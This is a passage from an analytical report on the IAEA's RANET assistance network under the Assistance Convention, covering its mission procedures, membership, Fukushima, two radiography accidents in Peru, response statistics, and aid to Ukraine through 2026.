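A carnet covers only goods that will leave the country again, so it suits detectors better than supplies the team will use up, such as medicines and disposable gloves. The requesting State has to arrange clearance for those supplies in some other way. The most useful preparation is probably to keep the equipment list up to date, so that the detectors in the crate match the ones on the form.

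### Two weeks in State E

The dates in the worked example show how long the agency expects these steps to take. The last column lists the main causes of delay at each step.

| Days after the request | Event | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | State E asks for help; the IAEA and four assisting States sign the plan | Approval to ask, payment terms, five signatures |
| 1 | State E signs | Its own signature, agreement to pay State D |
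| 2 | The plan takes effect | – |
| 5 | The field teams arrive | Visas, customs papers, flights |
| 6 | Work begins in the field and in State D's laboratories | Access to sites and patients |
| 8 | The teams take blood samples | – |
| 13 | The field teams leave | – |
| 14 | Laboratory staff count damaged chromosomes | – |

The teams arrive five days after the request, which is slower than in the four real emergencies of 1999 to 2002, when the first team arrived or set out within one to four days. The size of the mission explains part of the difference. Turkey received three doctors at first, while State E receives field teams with 15 members from three countries, plus two mobile laboratories. State E would have done better to ask for a few doctors immediately and the rest later, because the 75 people who need urgent treatment cannot wait most of a week.

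The paperwork in the example also goes remarkably well, with four governments making offers, agreeing to the same plan and signing it on the day of the request. State C says that its team will be ready to leave in 24 hours, but the mission does not arrive until three days after the plan takes effect. An official in State E should plan around the date a team will arrive rather than the date it will be ready to leave.

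Once the field teams arrive, their leaders form a joint command, which the mission leader chairs. The IEC nominates the mission leader, and all the assisting parties must agree to the choice. The mission leader reports to the agency at least once a day.

### Ending the mission

The mission normally ends when the teams complete the tasks in the plan. State E can end it earlier, and any assisting State may withdraw. The IAEA can also stop the mission if conditions remain unsafe or the requesting State does not keep to the plan.

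The mission leader writes a first report within a week, though the parties can extend this deadline after a major emergency. Within 60 days, the IAEA produces a fuller report on the emergency, the response and the lessons. It goes only to the requesting State and the helpers unless they agree to let the IAEA share it in confidence with other RANET members or publish a version of it.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to ask for help, but it also hides much of the evidence about how well the network works. A final report might show that a team waited three days for a visa, but if the governments involved do not want the report published, outsiders cannot compare that delay with others. Requesting States could agree to release the dates of each step without any information about patients or security.

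Governments can rehearse the early steps without an accident. In March 2019, according to Sinead Harvey of the IAEA, 39 states and three international organisations spent three days practising requests and offers in response to imaginary emergencies. Such an exercise can show that a warning point does not answer or that nobody knows who may approve an offer. It reveals less about customs, flights or whether a finance ministry would pay.

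### Membership and gaps

RANET has grown steadily but slowly since its launch.

| Date | Countries registered | Recent additions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | 4 | Finland, Mexico, Sri Lanka, United States |
| October 2013 | 23 | – |
| 2016 | 30 | Denmark |
| 2019 | 34 | – |
| January 2020 | 35 | India |
| November 2023 | 41 | Italy |
| March 2024 | 43 | – |

The network had 23 members according to slides from 2013, and the IAEA announced Denmark as the thirtieth. Harvey gave a total of 34 for 2019, and the IAEA (2020) welcomed India as the thirty-fifth member. After Italy registered, the IAEA (2023) put the total at 41. Gulf Today reported 43 members the following March, and other countries may have registered since.

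In the four years after India joined, the network added about two countries a year. Its 43 members in 2024 equalled about a third of the number of parties to the Convention. Some of the remaining parties probably have nothing to spare. Others may be willing to help but have never completed the form, and the Assistance Officer would have to learn about them some other way.

The number of members is a poor measure of how much help is available. Finland counted as one member in 2008 because it offered a laboratory. The United Arab Emirates also counts as one, with capabilities in five of the eight functional areas. Its list includes medical support and radiation surveys, for example, but not decontamination or source recovery. A country with a lost source would therefore find the number of recovery teams more useful than the total of 43 members.

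Coverage is thin in some regions. When Brazil became the network's thirty-sixth member, the IAEA counted it as only the third from its region, after Argentina and Mexico. CNEN, Brazil's nuclear energy commission, registered the country more than thirty years after asking for such a register. Saudi Arabia followed as the thirty-seventh member, according to the IAEA.

A nearby team has a shorter flight and often shares a language with the country it is helping. Mexico sent a field team to Honduras in 2010, which is close to what ERNET's founders had in mind when they planned for regional help. Until Brazil joined, Argentina was the only other country in the region that most of Mexico's southern neighbours could call. The IAEA had already listed regional distribution in its 2013 slides as one of the things RANET's continued success depended on.

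The network has also lacked some kinds of help. Until 2013, it concentrated on the consequences of an accident and had no functional area for advice on controlling a damaged reactor. An international exercise that year and a survey of members in 2016 revealed further needs, and in 2018 the agency added capabilities such as mapping radiation measurements. These changes gave governments new categories to register under, but a gap closes only when a government with the right people decides to register them.

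Medical teams that could travel may have been especially scarce. REAC/TS once described its response team as the only deployable part of the network. That may have been true of doctors in the early years, but it cannot have been true of every kind of help, because Sri Lanka had registered a source recovery team at the launch.

### Is the 2018 manual still current?

In early 2020, the IAEA called the 2018 manual the sixth and most recent edition. Previous editions appeared at intervals of two to five years, so by 2026 a seventh would be overdue, but it is unclear whether the agency has issued one. This matters to anyone on duty because the manual tells its users to remove older editions from their response systems. Before an emergency, a competent authority should ask the IEC which edition and forms are in force.

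## Fukushima without a request, and the missions that followed, 2011 to 2021

The Fukushima accident, the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl, began in March 2011, five years after the IAEA published the first RANET manual. Japan did not ask for help under the Convention, and the IAEA sent no team through the network. Over the next three years, Peru asked for help five times for two injured workers.

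### Offers within two hours

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Honshu. According to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2011*, the tsunami that followed was reportedly about 14 metres high, and the sea wall at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station was 5.7 metres high. The water left the station with one working emergency generator. The operators could not cool the reactors, had almost no instruments and worked in the dark. Hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings over the next four days.

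The earthquake struck at 05:46 universal time. The IAEA (2011) told its Board of Governors that the IEC reached Japan's official contact point at 07:21 and sent a formal offer of the agency's "good offices", meaning its services in arranging help, at 07:48. It repeated the offer the next day. It also asked RANET members what they could provide if Japan made a request. Twenty-two states and the European Commission eventually offered help, and the agency passed their official offers to Japan.

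The agency had therefore contacted possible helpers within about a day and needed only a request, but none came. The IAEA told its Board in a footnote that Japan had not invoked the Convention, and IAEA (2016) listed this among its findings on the international response. Neither passage gives a reason. Japan did keep other governments informed under the companion treaty on early notification, and by early June it had sent the agency more than 950 messages.

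### The help Japan accepted

The United States already had troops and bases in Japan. Its nuclear regulator sent reactor specialists, its Energy Department mapped contamination from aircraft, and its navy supplied barges of fresh water for cooling. South Korea sent boric acid.

Companies supplied much of the specialised equipment. Robots from the American firm iRobot entered the reactor buildings in April. Crews used long-armed concrete pumps from the German firm Putzmeister to pour water into the spent fuel pools. The French firm Areva and the American firm Kurion built equipment to clean the contaminated cooling water. A plant operator can buy or borrow a machine abroad without a treaty, but it then relies on a contract to settle who pays if the machine breaks or hurts someone.

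Japan also received teams from the IAEA, either by agreement or at its own request.

| Dates in 2011 | Team | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March to 18 April | Four radiation monitoring teams | Measured radiation 20 to 80 kilometres from the plant and around Tokyo |
| 26 to 31 March | Food safety team, with the Food and Agriculture Organization | Advised on testing food and protecting farming |
| 31 March to 7 April | One marine specialist | Joined seawater sampling about 30 kilometres offshore |
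| 3 to 12 April | Specialists in boiling water reactors | Met the operator and regulator, and visited the site |
| 24 May to 2 June | 18 fact-finding experts | Made a preliminary assessment of the accident |
| 7 to 14 October | International expert mission | Advised on cleaning up contaminated land |

Most of this work was checking, advising or fact-finding. The monitoring teams, for example, helped validate the Japanese authorities' much more extensive measurements and recommended combining all the results in one contamination map. The reactor specialists were the first international team to visit the damaged site, more than three weeks after the tsunami. Their findings helped the agency understand the information it was already receiving.

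The marine specialist and the October mission both went at Japan's request. The agency did not count either request as an invocation of the Convention, so whether a request counted depended on its legal basis. Foreign teams came without a formal request, which would probably have given them more legal protection, since Japan had accepted nearly all of the Convention's rules on immunity and liability.

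### Why Japan may not have asked

Japan had a large nuclear industry, well-equipped laboratories and hospitals that had treated the victims of the Tokaimura accident. It could measure contamination on a scale that no visiting team could match. The Fukushima accident caused no cases of acute radiation syndrome, so Japan did not need the medical help that states had most often sought under the Convention. It therefore had little use for foreign doctors or survey teams. But it did obtain robots, pumps and water treatment equipment from abroad, and its domestic capacity doesn't explain why it made no request under the Convention for these.

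Japan's alliance with the United States plausibly explains how it obtained some of that help. Officials in Tokyo knew whom to call in Washington, and American forces were already nearby. But the Convention allows one party to ask another directly, so Japan could have made the same call under the treaty. Brazil had received help both directly and through the IAEA in 1987. Because of the alliance, Japan did not need the agency as a go-between. The alliance also suggests that neither government thought the treaty's terms were worth the trouble of a formal request.

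RANET also had no category of help for a damaged reactor, as the IAEA acknowledged in the 2013 manual. This gap is weak evidence of why Japan made no request, because a state may ask for help that nobody has registered, and Japan did not request the surveys or decontamination help that RANET did cover.

There is better evidence that Japan had difficulty receiving aid. In a report to an IAEA ministerial conference in June 2011, the Japanese government admitted that it had no structure for matching foreign offers to needs at home. It was also dealing with a tsunami that had killed many thousands of people and wrecked roads and ports. The IAEA stationed a senior official in Japan to pass on offers, but someone in Tokyo still had to decide whether the equipment offered, such as a pump, would fit. Japan could not sort through the offers it had from 22 countries, so it had little reason to invite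 more.

Some observers suspect that Japan was reluctant to admit that it needed help. There is no direct evidence for this, and Japan's willingness to receive American specialists and IAEA teams counts against it. Officials might still have disliked making a formal request, which would have reached other governments through an official channel. Without minutes or testimony from the people who decided, this cannot be ruled out.

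Japan probably made no request mainly because its officials could already call allies and suppliers directly for help. A register of other contacts would have added little.

### Advice and equipment for damaged reactors

The accident also left other governments unsure what to tell their citizens in Japan. The United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres. According to the IAEA, governments generally did not explain such differences well, which occasionally caused confusion and concern.

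In September 2011, the agency's member states endorsed an action plan that gave it a larger role in such an emergency. The agency was to analyse what might happen next, as well as pass on information it had verified. To do so, it could draw on specialists from national teams through RANET. A meeting in early 2012 proposed that the network also cover advice on controlling the emergency at the plant.

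The 2013 manual added eight capabilities for nuclear installations, which the IAEA described in slides that October. Three concern power reactors:

- Design advisers understand the plant's systems and can suggest ways to limit the damage.
- Operations advisers judge which systems still work and how staff could use them.
- Accident analysts calculate how the accident may develop and how much radioactive material could escape.

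Four others cover research reactors, fuel factories, spent fuel stores and reprocessing plants. The last covers specialised technology such as robots and drones. A state that registers such technology must also offer people who can program, operate and repair it on site. This condition is sensible, because without an operator, overworked officials would have to store a robot they couldn't use.

In response to lessons from Japan, the agency added an option to register equipment by itself. This option also covers cooling and purification systems, ventilation systems and aircraft. The change suggests that the agency had recognized how difficult it was to match offers to needs. With a register, an official can see before an accident what sort of generator a country might lend.

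A foreign generator would probably not have saved the reactors at Fukushima. Power-supply vehicles from elsewhere in Japan reached the site on the first night, but crews took until the next afternoon to connect one, and the first hydrogen explosion then damaged the cable. By then, fuel in one reactor had melted. Equipment from another country would have arrived even later and been just as hard to connect.

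The new register is therefore more useful for the weeks and months of cooling and cleaning that follow. Advisers can help sooner because they can work from home. But they need reliable measurements from the plant, and the operators at Fukushima had very few. Advisers also need to understand the reactor's design, so a country that depends on one unusual design would do well to find out before an accident who else understands it.

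### Three requests for one worker in Chilca

Late on 11 January 2012, three workers in the Peruvian district of Chilca began checking pipe welds with a radiography camera. This device pushes a strong iridium-192 source along a flexible guide tube to the weld, where the radiation passes through the metal and exposes a film. The source should then return to its shield inside the camera, but this time it stuck in the tube. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Chilca* (2018), the crew made 97 exposures in about two and a half hours without checking where the source was.

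One worker had repeatedly handled the tube close to the source. He noticed the problem when he dismantled the equipment, and two colleagues soon returned the source safely to the camera. He began vomiting around that time, but a local clinic diagnosed a stomach problem. On 15 January, his left index finger turned red. The company then realised that its workers had received high doses and telephoned the Peruvian Institute of Nuclear Energy (IPEN).

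IPEN reported the accident to the IAEA on 19 January. The IEC offered help the same day, and Peru asked for it on 20 January. A team of two French medical experts and a leader from the IEC landed in Lima on 22 January.

The team had to work out how much radiation the worker had received. His personal dosimeter indicated a whole-body dose of about 7 gray, which would often be fatal, but his symptoms were too mild for that. Peruvian specialists reconstructed the accident and estimated about 4.4 gray. One of the French experts took blood samples back to France after a day, and a laboratory there counted damaged chromosomes and estimated 1.86 gray. It also found that the dose was very uneven, with 2.5 to 3.5 gray to the upper body.

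A French laboratory also tested tooth enamel, which retains traces of radiation exposure for years, and estimated 3 to 4 gray. These results do not necessarily conflict, because each sample came from a different part of an unevenly exposed body. The dosimeter recorded the dose only where the worker wore it. His fingers received far more than the rest of him, with an estimated 20 to 50 gray to the ends of both hands.

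The visitors wanted to see the accident site, but IPEN said there was too little time to arrange it. They had to rely on a reconstruction that IPEN had carried out the day before they arrived. The model plan for RANET missions now requires access to all necessary places, but a visit still depends on someone at the site letting the mission in.

Before leaving on 26 January, the team advised Peru to ask for specialised treatment at once, since the worker's bone marrow might fail within ten days. Peru did so on 1 February. The Percy hospital near Paris, which had treated patients from Georgia, offered a place the next day. The IEC had also asked governments for money, which the United States offered on 3 February. Peru accepted, the IEC completed a plan, and the patient reached Percy on 6 February. He went home in mid-May.

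By the end of the year, his hands hurt and the grafted skin was shrinking. Doctors in Peru discussed his condition with the IEC and French specialists in late January 2013, but Peru did not make its third request until 18 May. Chile agreed on 20 June to treat him. He travelled there for tests in July and returned on 4 August. Three days later, surgeons amputated the affected fingers on both hands. He also received four injections of stem cells grown from his own bone marrow. By September, his wounds had healed and he had no pain.

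### A source in a vest pocket in Ventanilla

A similar accident happened at a chemical plant in Ventanilla, Peru, on 14 February 2014. A radiographer was working on a platform 12 metres above the ground. Between welds, he hung the guide tube round his neck and put its end in the left pocket of his vest, unaware that the iridium source was still inside. His dosimeter sounded an alarm, but he could not hear it over the machinery.

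He heard the alarm when he walked to a quieter part of the plant. His colleagues had the source back in its shield at 03:25, less than an hour after the dangerous work began. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Ventanilla*, the crew told its manager at 04:10, and the company began notifying the authorities twenty minutes later. Reddening appeared on the man's left hip within 12 hours. Because the accident had been recognized that night, doctors had reason to suspect radiation from the start.

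Peru nevertheless took 69 days to ask for help. It reported the accident to the IAEA on 5 March, and the agency asked for more information. The agency did not learn how ill the worker was until 23 April. It offered help that day, and Peru made a formal request the next. Four specialists, two from France, one from Brazil and one from the IAEA, worked in Peru from 29 April to 2 May. A laboratory in Argentina also estimated the worker's dose.

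The radiation endangered his hip and upper thigh, where Peruvian specialists estimated a dose of 12 to 24 gray. His whole-body dose was below one gray, so it had not injured his bone marrow. Peru asked on 9 June for him to be treated abroad. On 21 July he entered the Marcilio Dias Naval Hospital in Rio de Janeiro, which had treated victims from Goiânia 27 years earlier.

French specialists taught their Brazilian colleagues to combine surgery guided by dose estimates with injections of the patient's own stem cells. The patient also had two skin grafts and two months of oxygen treatment. He left hospital on 6 November and was in good health three years later.

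But his wound already contained dead tissue when he reached Rio. The IAEA concluded that surgery and stem cells before that stage would have significantly reduced his pain, the risk of infection and the length of his stay. This is unusually clear evidence that a late request can harm a patient. The agency called the notification process "adequate", which seems generous because, by its own account, news of his condition took more than two months to reach Vienna.

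### How long Peru waited, and who paid

| Peru's request | Help sought | First result | Days from request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2012 | Medical advice and dose estimates | Team in Lima on 22 January | 2 |
| 1 February 2012 | Hospital treatment | Patient in France on 6 February | 5 |
| 18 May 2013 | Further treatment | Patient admitted in Chile on 4 August | 78 |
| 24 April 2014 | Medical assessment and advice | Team in Peru on 29 April | 5 |
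| 9 June 2014 | Hospital treatment | Patient in Brazil on 21 July | 42 |

The teams arrived about as quickly as those sent to Turkey and Thailand. Treatment abroad took longer in three of the four cases since 2002 with known dates: these two transfers to South American hospitals and that of the Lia patients, who waited three weeks. The fast transfer to France shows that the delay is avoidable. Percy had the specialists ready, and the United States solved the funding problem within two days.

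That American offer was unusual because the United States paid for treatment that another country provided. Article 7 of the Convention deals only with costs between the state that asks and the state that helps. The plan for this transfer set out which costs the IAEA, France, Peru and the United States would each pay. A hospital may have a bed for a patient but no money to treat them, so it made sense to ask for beds and money separately.

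Chile treated its patient free of charge. The treatment in Brazil cost neither the patient nor the Peruvian authorities anything. But the Ventanilla worker had no insurance for treatment abroad, and the IAEA reports that this was a factor in the discussion and decision about moving him. It wanted governments to encourage radiography companies, whose sources can destroy a hand, to insure their workers for such treatment.

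Neither Chile nor Brazil appears to have belonged to RANET when it treated these patients, since Argentina and Mexico were the region's only members before Brazil joined. The agency found these hospitals by asking parties to the Convention more widely. In both cases, French specialists provided the rare expertise and a hospital closer to Peru admitted the patients. A search limited to registered teams might have missed these hospitals.

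Peru had made declarations rejecting the Convention's detailed rules on immunity and the duty to take over claims against helpers, but France still sent doctors. They mostly gave advice in Peru, and the operations took place in France, Chile and Brazil, where the declarations would have made little difference.

### South Africa and Lebanon

In 2018, South Africa asked for help after a patient received too much radiation. The IAEA's mission gave medical advice and drew on capabilities registered in RANET, according to the agency's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*.

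Lebanon's case was different because nobody was known to have a radiation injury. On 4 August 2020, a large store of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut. The explosion was chemical, but a wrecked port and damaged hospitals may contain radioactive sources that someone has to find and check. At Lebanon's request, the IAEA sent a team in September, and the team apparently found no raised radiation levels.

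With a result like that, crews can clear rubble without fearing every metal object, and officials can answer rumours.

### Fourteen years of counts

The IEC opened in 2005. The IAEA has published yearly counts of its work from then until 2018.

| Year | Events recorded | Events with an IEC response | Offers of good offices | Assistance missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 170 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| 2006 | 168 | 29 | 9 | 1 |
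| 2007 | 140 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| 2008 | 183 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 211 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| 2010 | 148 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 2011 | 105 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2012 | 219 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| 2013 | 219 | 51 | 18 | 2 |
| 2014 | 240 | 39 | 17 | 2 |
| 2015 | 264 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 2016 | 234 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| 2017 | 206 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 313 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2,820** | **430** | **120** | **19** |

The agency sent slightly more than one mission a year, or about one for every 148 events it recorded. That ratio can understate how much the treaty's more than one hundred parties used it, because the agency counts as an event anything that involves radiation or might do so, including cases it hears about from news reports and earthquake alerts. An earthquake near a reactor can count even if the reactor shuts down safely. The rise from 206 events in 2017 to 313 in 2018 may therefore reflect better alerts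 rather than more accidents.

An IEC response is any action the agency took, which could be much less than sending a team. When the agency offers its good offices, it proposes help before the state has asked for it. Some of the offers in 2018 followed earthquakes or lost radioactive sources, so many recipients probably needed nothing. The ratio of 120 offers to 19 missions is therefore weak evidence that governments were too proud to accept.

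The number of assistance missions also differs from the number of trips. Under the 2013 manual, a laboratory can carry out an assistance mission while working entirely from its own country. Conversely, the agency had sent at least seven teams to Japan by early June 2011 but counted only one assistance mission worldwide that year. It must have excluded most or all of the teams sent to Japan, presumably because Japan had not invoked the Convention.

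A single accident can also lead to several missions. The agency describes three for the Chilca worker and two for the Ventanilla worker. If it counted each mission in the year it began, these two industrial accidents in Peru account for five of the seven missions from 2012 to 2014.

The series has no column for requests. A request normally leads to a mission, as all five of Peru's did, but the agency might instead give advice by telephone, or the government might withdraw the request. The count of 19 missions is therefore a rough guide to the number of requests and could be too low.

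Other totals depend on where the counting starts and what it includes. In its account of the Chilca accident, the IAEA says that it has provided help under the Convention since 1988, which leaves out Brazil's request of 1987. Including reviews and training can inflate a total much more. In 2018 the agency sent one assistance mission, to South Africa. It also carried out two reviews of national emergency arrangements and provided 32 advisory services on preparedness. Counting all of these as emergency help would give a total of 35 for the year instead of one.

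The agency's figures may also miss requests that one government makes directly to another. The Convention allows such requests, and the IAEA can count them only if someone reports them.

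## Ukraine and attacks on nuclear sites, 2022 to 2026

The IAEA has been helping Ukraine for more than four years, during a war in which Russian forces have occupied two nuclear sites. The agency's best-documented missions before 2022 lasted a week or two. Most of the help to Ukraine aims to prevent a nuclear accident, whereas nearly all earlier requests came after one.

### Three requests in April 2022

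Russian troops reached the closed power station at Chornobyl (the Ukrainian spelling of Chernobyl) on 24 February 2022. Ukraine's nuclear regulator alerted the IEC that morning under the companion treaty on early notification. On 4 March, Russian forces took the six-reactor Zaporizhzhya power station, the largest in Ukraine.

Ukraine made three requests the following month, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022):

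- On 5 April, it asked the agency to assess a research installation in Kharkiv, the Neutron Source, which had come under heavy shelling.
- On 7 April, its State Emergency Service asked for a small amount of equipment.
- On 22 April, the regulator sent a full list, which included radiation monitors, protective clothing, vehicles, diesel generators and spare parts.

The full list came 57 days after the invasion. Russian forces stayed at Chornobyl until 31 March, and the regulator had lost direct contact with the site, so it could hardly have known earlier what its laboratories there would need. Some help arrived before the written requests. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, brought a first batch of equipment when he visited the South Ukraine power station in late March. He and Ukrainian officials agreed that the agency would be the single point of contact for such technical help.

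The IAEA cited its own statutory functions and the Assistance Convention as the legal bases for supplying the equipment on the list. Its reliance on the Convention is open to question, because the Convention covers accidents and emergencies, and Ukraine had declared neither. Moser's reading, in which a radiological emergency can exist before anyone is harmed, would cover a reactor under shellfire. That reading is harder to apply to new office computers for a regulator, but the agency's statutory functions are broader and cover them.

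By 2025, the IAEA described the basis slightly differently, citing its statutory functions and the Convention's "operational arrangements", meaning RANET and the emergency communication manual. This wording refers more to the system built around the treaty than to the treaty's own obligations. The requests for safety equipment still count as invocations of the Convention because the IAEA treats them as made at least partly under it.

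### One shipment from request to arrival

The regulator sent its list of 22 April through USIE, the IAEA's restricted website for emergencies. The IAEA announced at the time that the request was addressed to the agency and 31 member states. Ukraine had no reason to hide its needs, but a government that wanted discretion would have named fewer states.

Twelve states registered in RANET offered equipment. Australia donated some of what Ukraine wanted, and the IAEA bought more with money from France. The shipment contained more than 160 dosimeters and radiation monitors, along with hundreds of body suits, masks, gloves and other protective items. It reached Ukraine in about July 2022, roughly three months after the request. According to the IAEA, this was the first shipment to Ukraine organised through RANET, and it arrived despite "significant logistical and other hurdles".

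In the RANET manual's hypothetical accident, field teams arrive after five days, but they bring their own detectors. For Ukraine, the IAEA had to agree priorities with several Ukrainian organisations, buy some of the goods and move everything into a country at war. Small consignments could go faster. Grossi's delegation delivered some of the most urgently needed equipment to Chornobyl between 25 and 28 April, within three weeks of the emergency service's request.

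The agency still matches requests with offers in much the same way. Its staff assess each need, agree on priorities with Ukraine, and check with other donors to avoid duplicate purchases. A state then donates the equipment, or the agency buys it with donors' money, and the agency arranges delivery to the recipient's door, according to the IAEA's *Assistance to Ukraine*.

By buying equipment, the IAEA can supply items that no state would register. In July 2025, the Ukrainian enterprise USIE Izotop, which handles radioactive material for hospitals and industry, received a lorry paid for by the European Union and Sweden. A government that already owned such a lorry would probably need it at home. The IAEA reports that its staff helped ensure that the lorry's design accounted for safety and security.

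### What Ukraine has received

The most detailed totals come from the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), which covers the period up to 29 August 2025. The last column combines goods awaiting delivery and those the agency was still buying.

| Programme | Requests | Deliveries | Value delivered | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security equipment | 18 | 104 | €16.9 million | Over €6.1 million |
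| Medical help for plant staff | 7 | 44 | €2.1 million | About €2.2 million |
| Flood recovery in Kherson | 3 | 4 | €0.2 million | Over €2.1 million |
| **Total** | **23** | **152** | **€19.2 million** | **Over €10.4 million** |

The agency counts 23 official requests in all, although the three programmes add up to 28. Some requests presumably covered more than one programme.

An average delivery was worth about €126,000. Deliveries have become much more frequent. The IAEA had counted 59 by September 2024, two years after its first resident team reached Zaporizhzhya, so well over half of the 152 came in the following year. About a third of the goods by value had still not arrived in August 2025. The agency's totals do not link deliveries to requests, so nobody can calculate an average wait from them, but with this much on order, the programme is clearly not supplying goods within days.

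The total had passed €21 million by about December 2025, according to Reform.news' *IAEA Says Chernobyl Sarcophagus Has Lost Its Key Functions After February Attack*. In a spring 2026 statement carried by the United Nations information service ReliefWeb, Grossi said the medical part came to four ambulances and nearly €3 million in supplies.

### Gifts, cash and the agency's own money

By August 2025, 26 states and the European Union had offered the IAEA money for its work in Ukraine, and 13 states had offered equipment. Nine states had offered both, making 30 states in total. China and Saudi Arabia were among those offering money.

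In September 2022, 12 states registered in RANET were offering equipment, and 11 states and organisations were offering money, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), a report to its Board with the same title as the April report. Over the next three years, the number of equipment donors rose by one to 13, while the number of cash donors rose by 16 to 27.

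Most of RANET's work as a source of donated equipment therefore took place in the first few months. States have a limited number of spare detectors to give away, whereas money can buy whatever Ukraine needs next. Donating equipment can also take more negotiation than giving money. In summer 2025, more than three years after the first list, the agency was still working on an Assistance Action Plan with Canada and Ukraine for the last of three Canadian shipments. It had also just resumed talks about a Japanese donation.

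These figures count every offer equally, whatever its size, so they do not identify the biggest donors. Some donors appear repeatedly in the agency's descriptions of individual deliveries. In summer 2025, Belgium and Japan each paid for deliveries under two of the three programmes. Australia, the European Union, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom also paid for safety equipment, while Austria, France and Norway contributed to the medical deliveries. Japan and the United Kingdom had also helped to fund an earlier batch, which included a forklift for Izotop, according to Modern Power Systems' *IAEA steps up assistance to Ukraine’s nuclear industry*.

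Germany plans to provide another €1 million for safety at Ukraine's nuclear plants, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's *ФРГ выделит Украине миллион евро на обеспечение безопасности АЭС* (2026), which cites the German news agency DPA.

The money that states offer is extrabudgetary, meaning that they give it on top of their regular dues to the IAEA. The agency describes only two ways of meeting Ukraine's requests for equipment, donated goods and purchases with extrabudgetary money, and neither draws on its regular budget. Its staff still have to assess needs, place orders and arrange transport, but it is unclear how much of their time the regular budget covers.

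Ukraine does not appear to repay any of this assistance. Article 7's open question about costs has mattered less here because donors pay in advance. But the agency can buy only what donors are willing to fund. In August 2025, Ukraine was waiting for many more items that the agency had not yet allocated money for.

### From dosimeters to substations

The aid has spread well beyond radiation. In April 2023, the agency announced medical help for power plant staff because its experts had seen operators working under constant stress with too few colleagues. Since then, it has supplied an ultrasound scanner and X-ray equipment, and British experts have trained the plants' psychologists. This help matters for nuclear safety because exhausted operators make mistakes.

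The connection is weaker for the aid to Kherson, which flooded after the Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023. The IAEA sent a regional laboratory a diesel generator and a PCR machine for detecting diseases. The agency justifies this help by citing the machine's origins in nuclear research and its own experience in water, health and farming. Its 2025 report cites the Convention for the safety equipment but not for the flood or medical programmes, so those requests are better left out of a count of how often the Convention was invoked.

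Electricity has become a larger part of the work, because the pumps that cool reactor fuel normally run on power from the grid. In early 2026, damage to the grid disconnected one Ukrainian reactor and left the Chornobyl site on diesel generators for about an hour. Inshe.tv reported that three IAEA teams were visiting ten substations at the time, on the second such mission in two months. In October 2026, the agency was preparing to visit 19 substations, according to Укрінформ's *МАГАТЕ направить місії на 19 електропідстанцій України* (2026).

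The IAEA has also begun to supply equipment to power companies. In March 2026, the regional grid operator in Mykolaiv received equipment for finding faults quickly, according to UNN's *IAEA handed over new energy equipment to Ukraine to protect grids*. Repairing a substation may do more to prevent a reactor accident than supplying more dosimeters. But RANET's eight fields of help do not include power grids, so Ukraine depends on the agency's flexibility and its donors' consent for this work.

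Since April 2022, the agency has offered, as part of the programme, to send an expert team at once if an accident happens. This is the kind of help the Convention most clearly describes, and the IAEA's assistance page explicitly places it under the treaty. The offer has remained unused, and according to the page, no emergency in Ukraine had required it. Nobody has therefore tested how quickly a foreign team could reach a damaged Ukrainian reactor during the war.

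### Teams that stay

The IAEA also keeps its own staff at Ukraine's five nuclear power sites. The first team stayed at Zaporizhzhya after Grossi visited in September 2022, and teams moved into Chornobyl, Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine in January 2023. Up to 14 people are present at any time, and they rotate every few weeks. By the end of August 2025, 176 staff had taken part in 217 missions and spent a total of 474 months in the country.

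These people work for the agency and are not Field Assistance Teams, since no state has registered them in RANET. They walk round the sites, talk to managers and compare conditions with Grossi's "seven pillars", a list of what a nuclear site needs in wartime, including intact buildings, rested staff, outside power and working communications with the regulator. They do not repair equipment or treat patients. Some are safeguards inspectors, who check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

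Adding the 217 missions to the 152 deliveries would be misleading, because the resident teams are closer to observers than to emergency workers. Ukraine did ask for the teams, however, and donors help to pay for them. The teams also improve the material aid, because they see what is broken. They might be the first foreigners to report an accident, but two or three people at each site could do little to control one.

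The agency sometimes adds specialists to its resident teams. In February 2025, a drone damaged the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. Later that year, the regulator asked for a full safety assessment, and extra specialists joined the resident team to carry it out, according to the IAEA's *Update 330*.

### Zaporizhzhya, where the owner cannot open the gate

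The Convention relies on the requesting State to admit, direct and protect a visiting team. Ukraine can promise all of this at Rivne but not at Zaporizhzhya, where Russian soldiers control entry to the plant.

Ukraine would still normally be the state to request help for the plant. In October 2022, the United Nations General Assembly declared that Russia's attempt to annex the region around the plant had no validity, and the IAEA complies with that resolution. But the Ukrainian regulator suspended its inspections in April 2022 and has supervised the plant from a distance since then. After shelling in August 2022, the regulator described its contact with the plant as "very limited and fragmentary", with only mobile phones and email working, according to the IAEA (2022). Ukrainian officials might therefore have to request help with little information about the reactor's condition.

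Russia is also a party to the Convention and could seek help for Russian towns in the path of a plume. A Russian request for help at the plant would be far more awkward. The agency would contradict the General Assembly's resolution if it accepted the request as coming from the host state, but refusing might delay help that people on both sides of the front line needed.

It would be more practical for Ukraine to make the request and for Russia to agree separately to let the team through. The resident team already works roughly this way. Ukraine requested its presence, and in June 2025 Grossi travelled to Kaliningrad to discuss its safe rotation with the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. This arrangement took a long time to establish, with the first IAEA team reaching the plant almost six months after Russian forces seized it.

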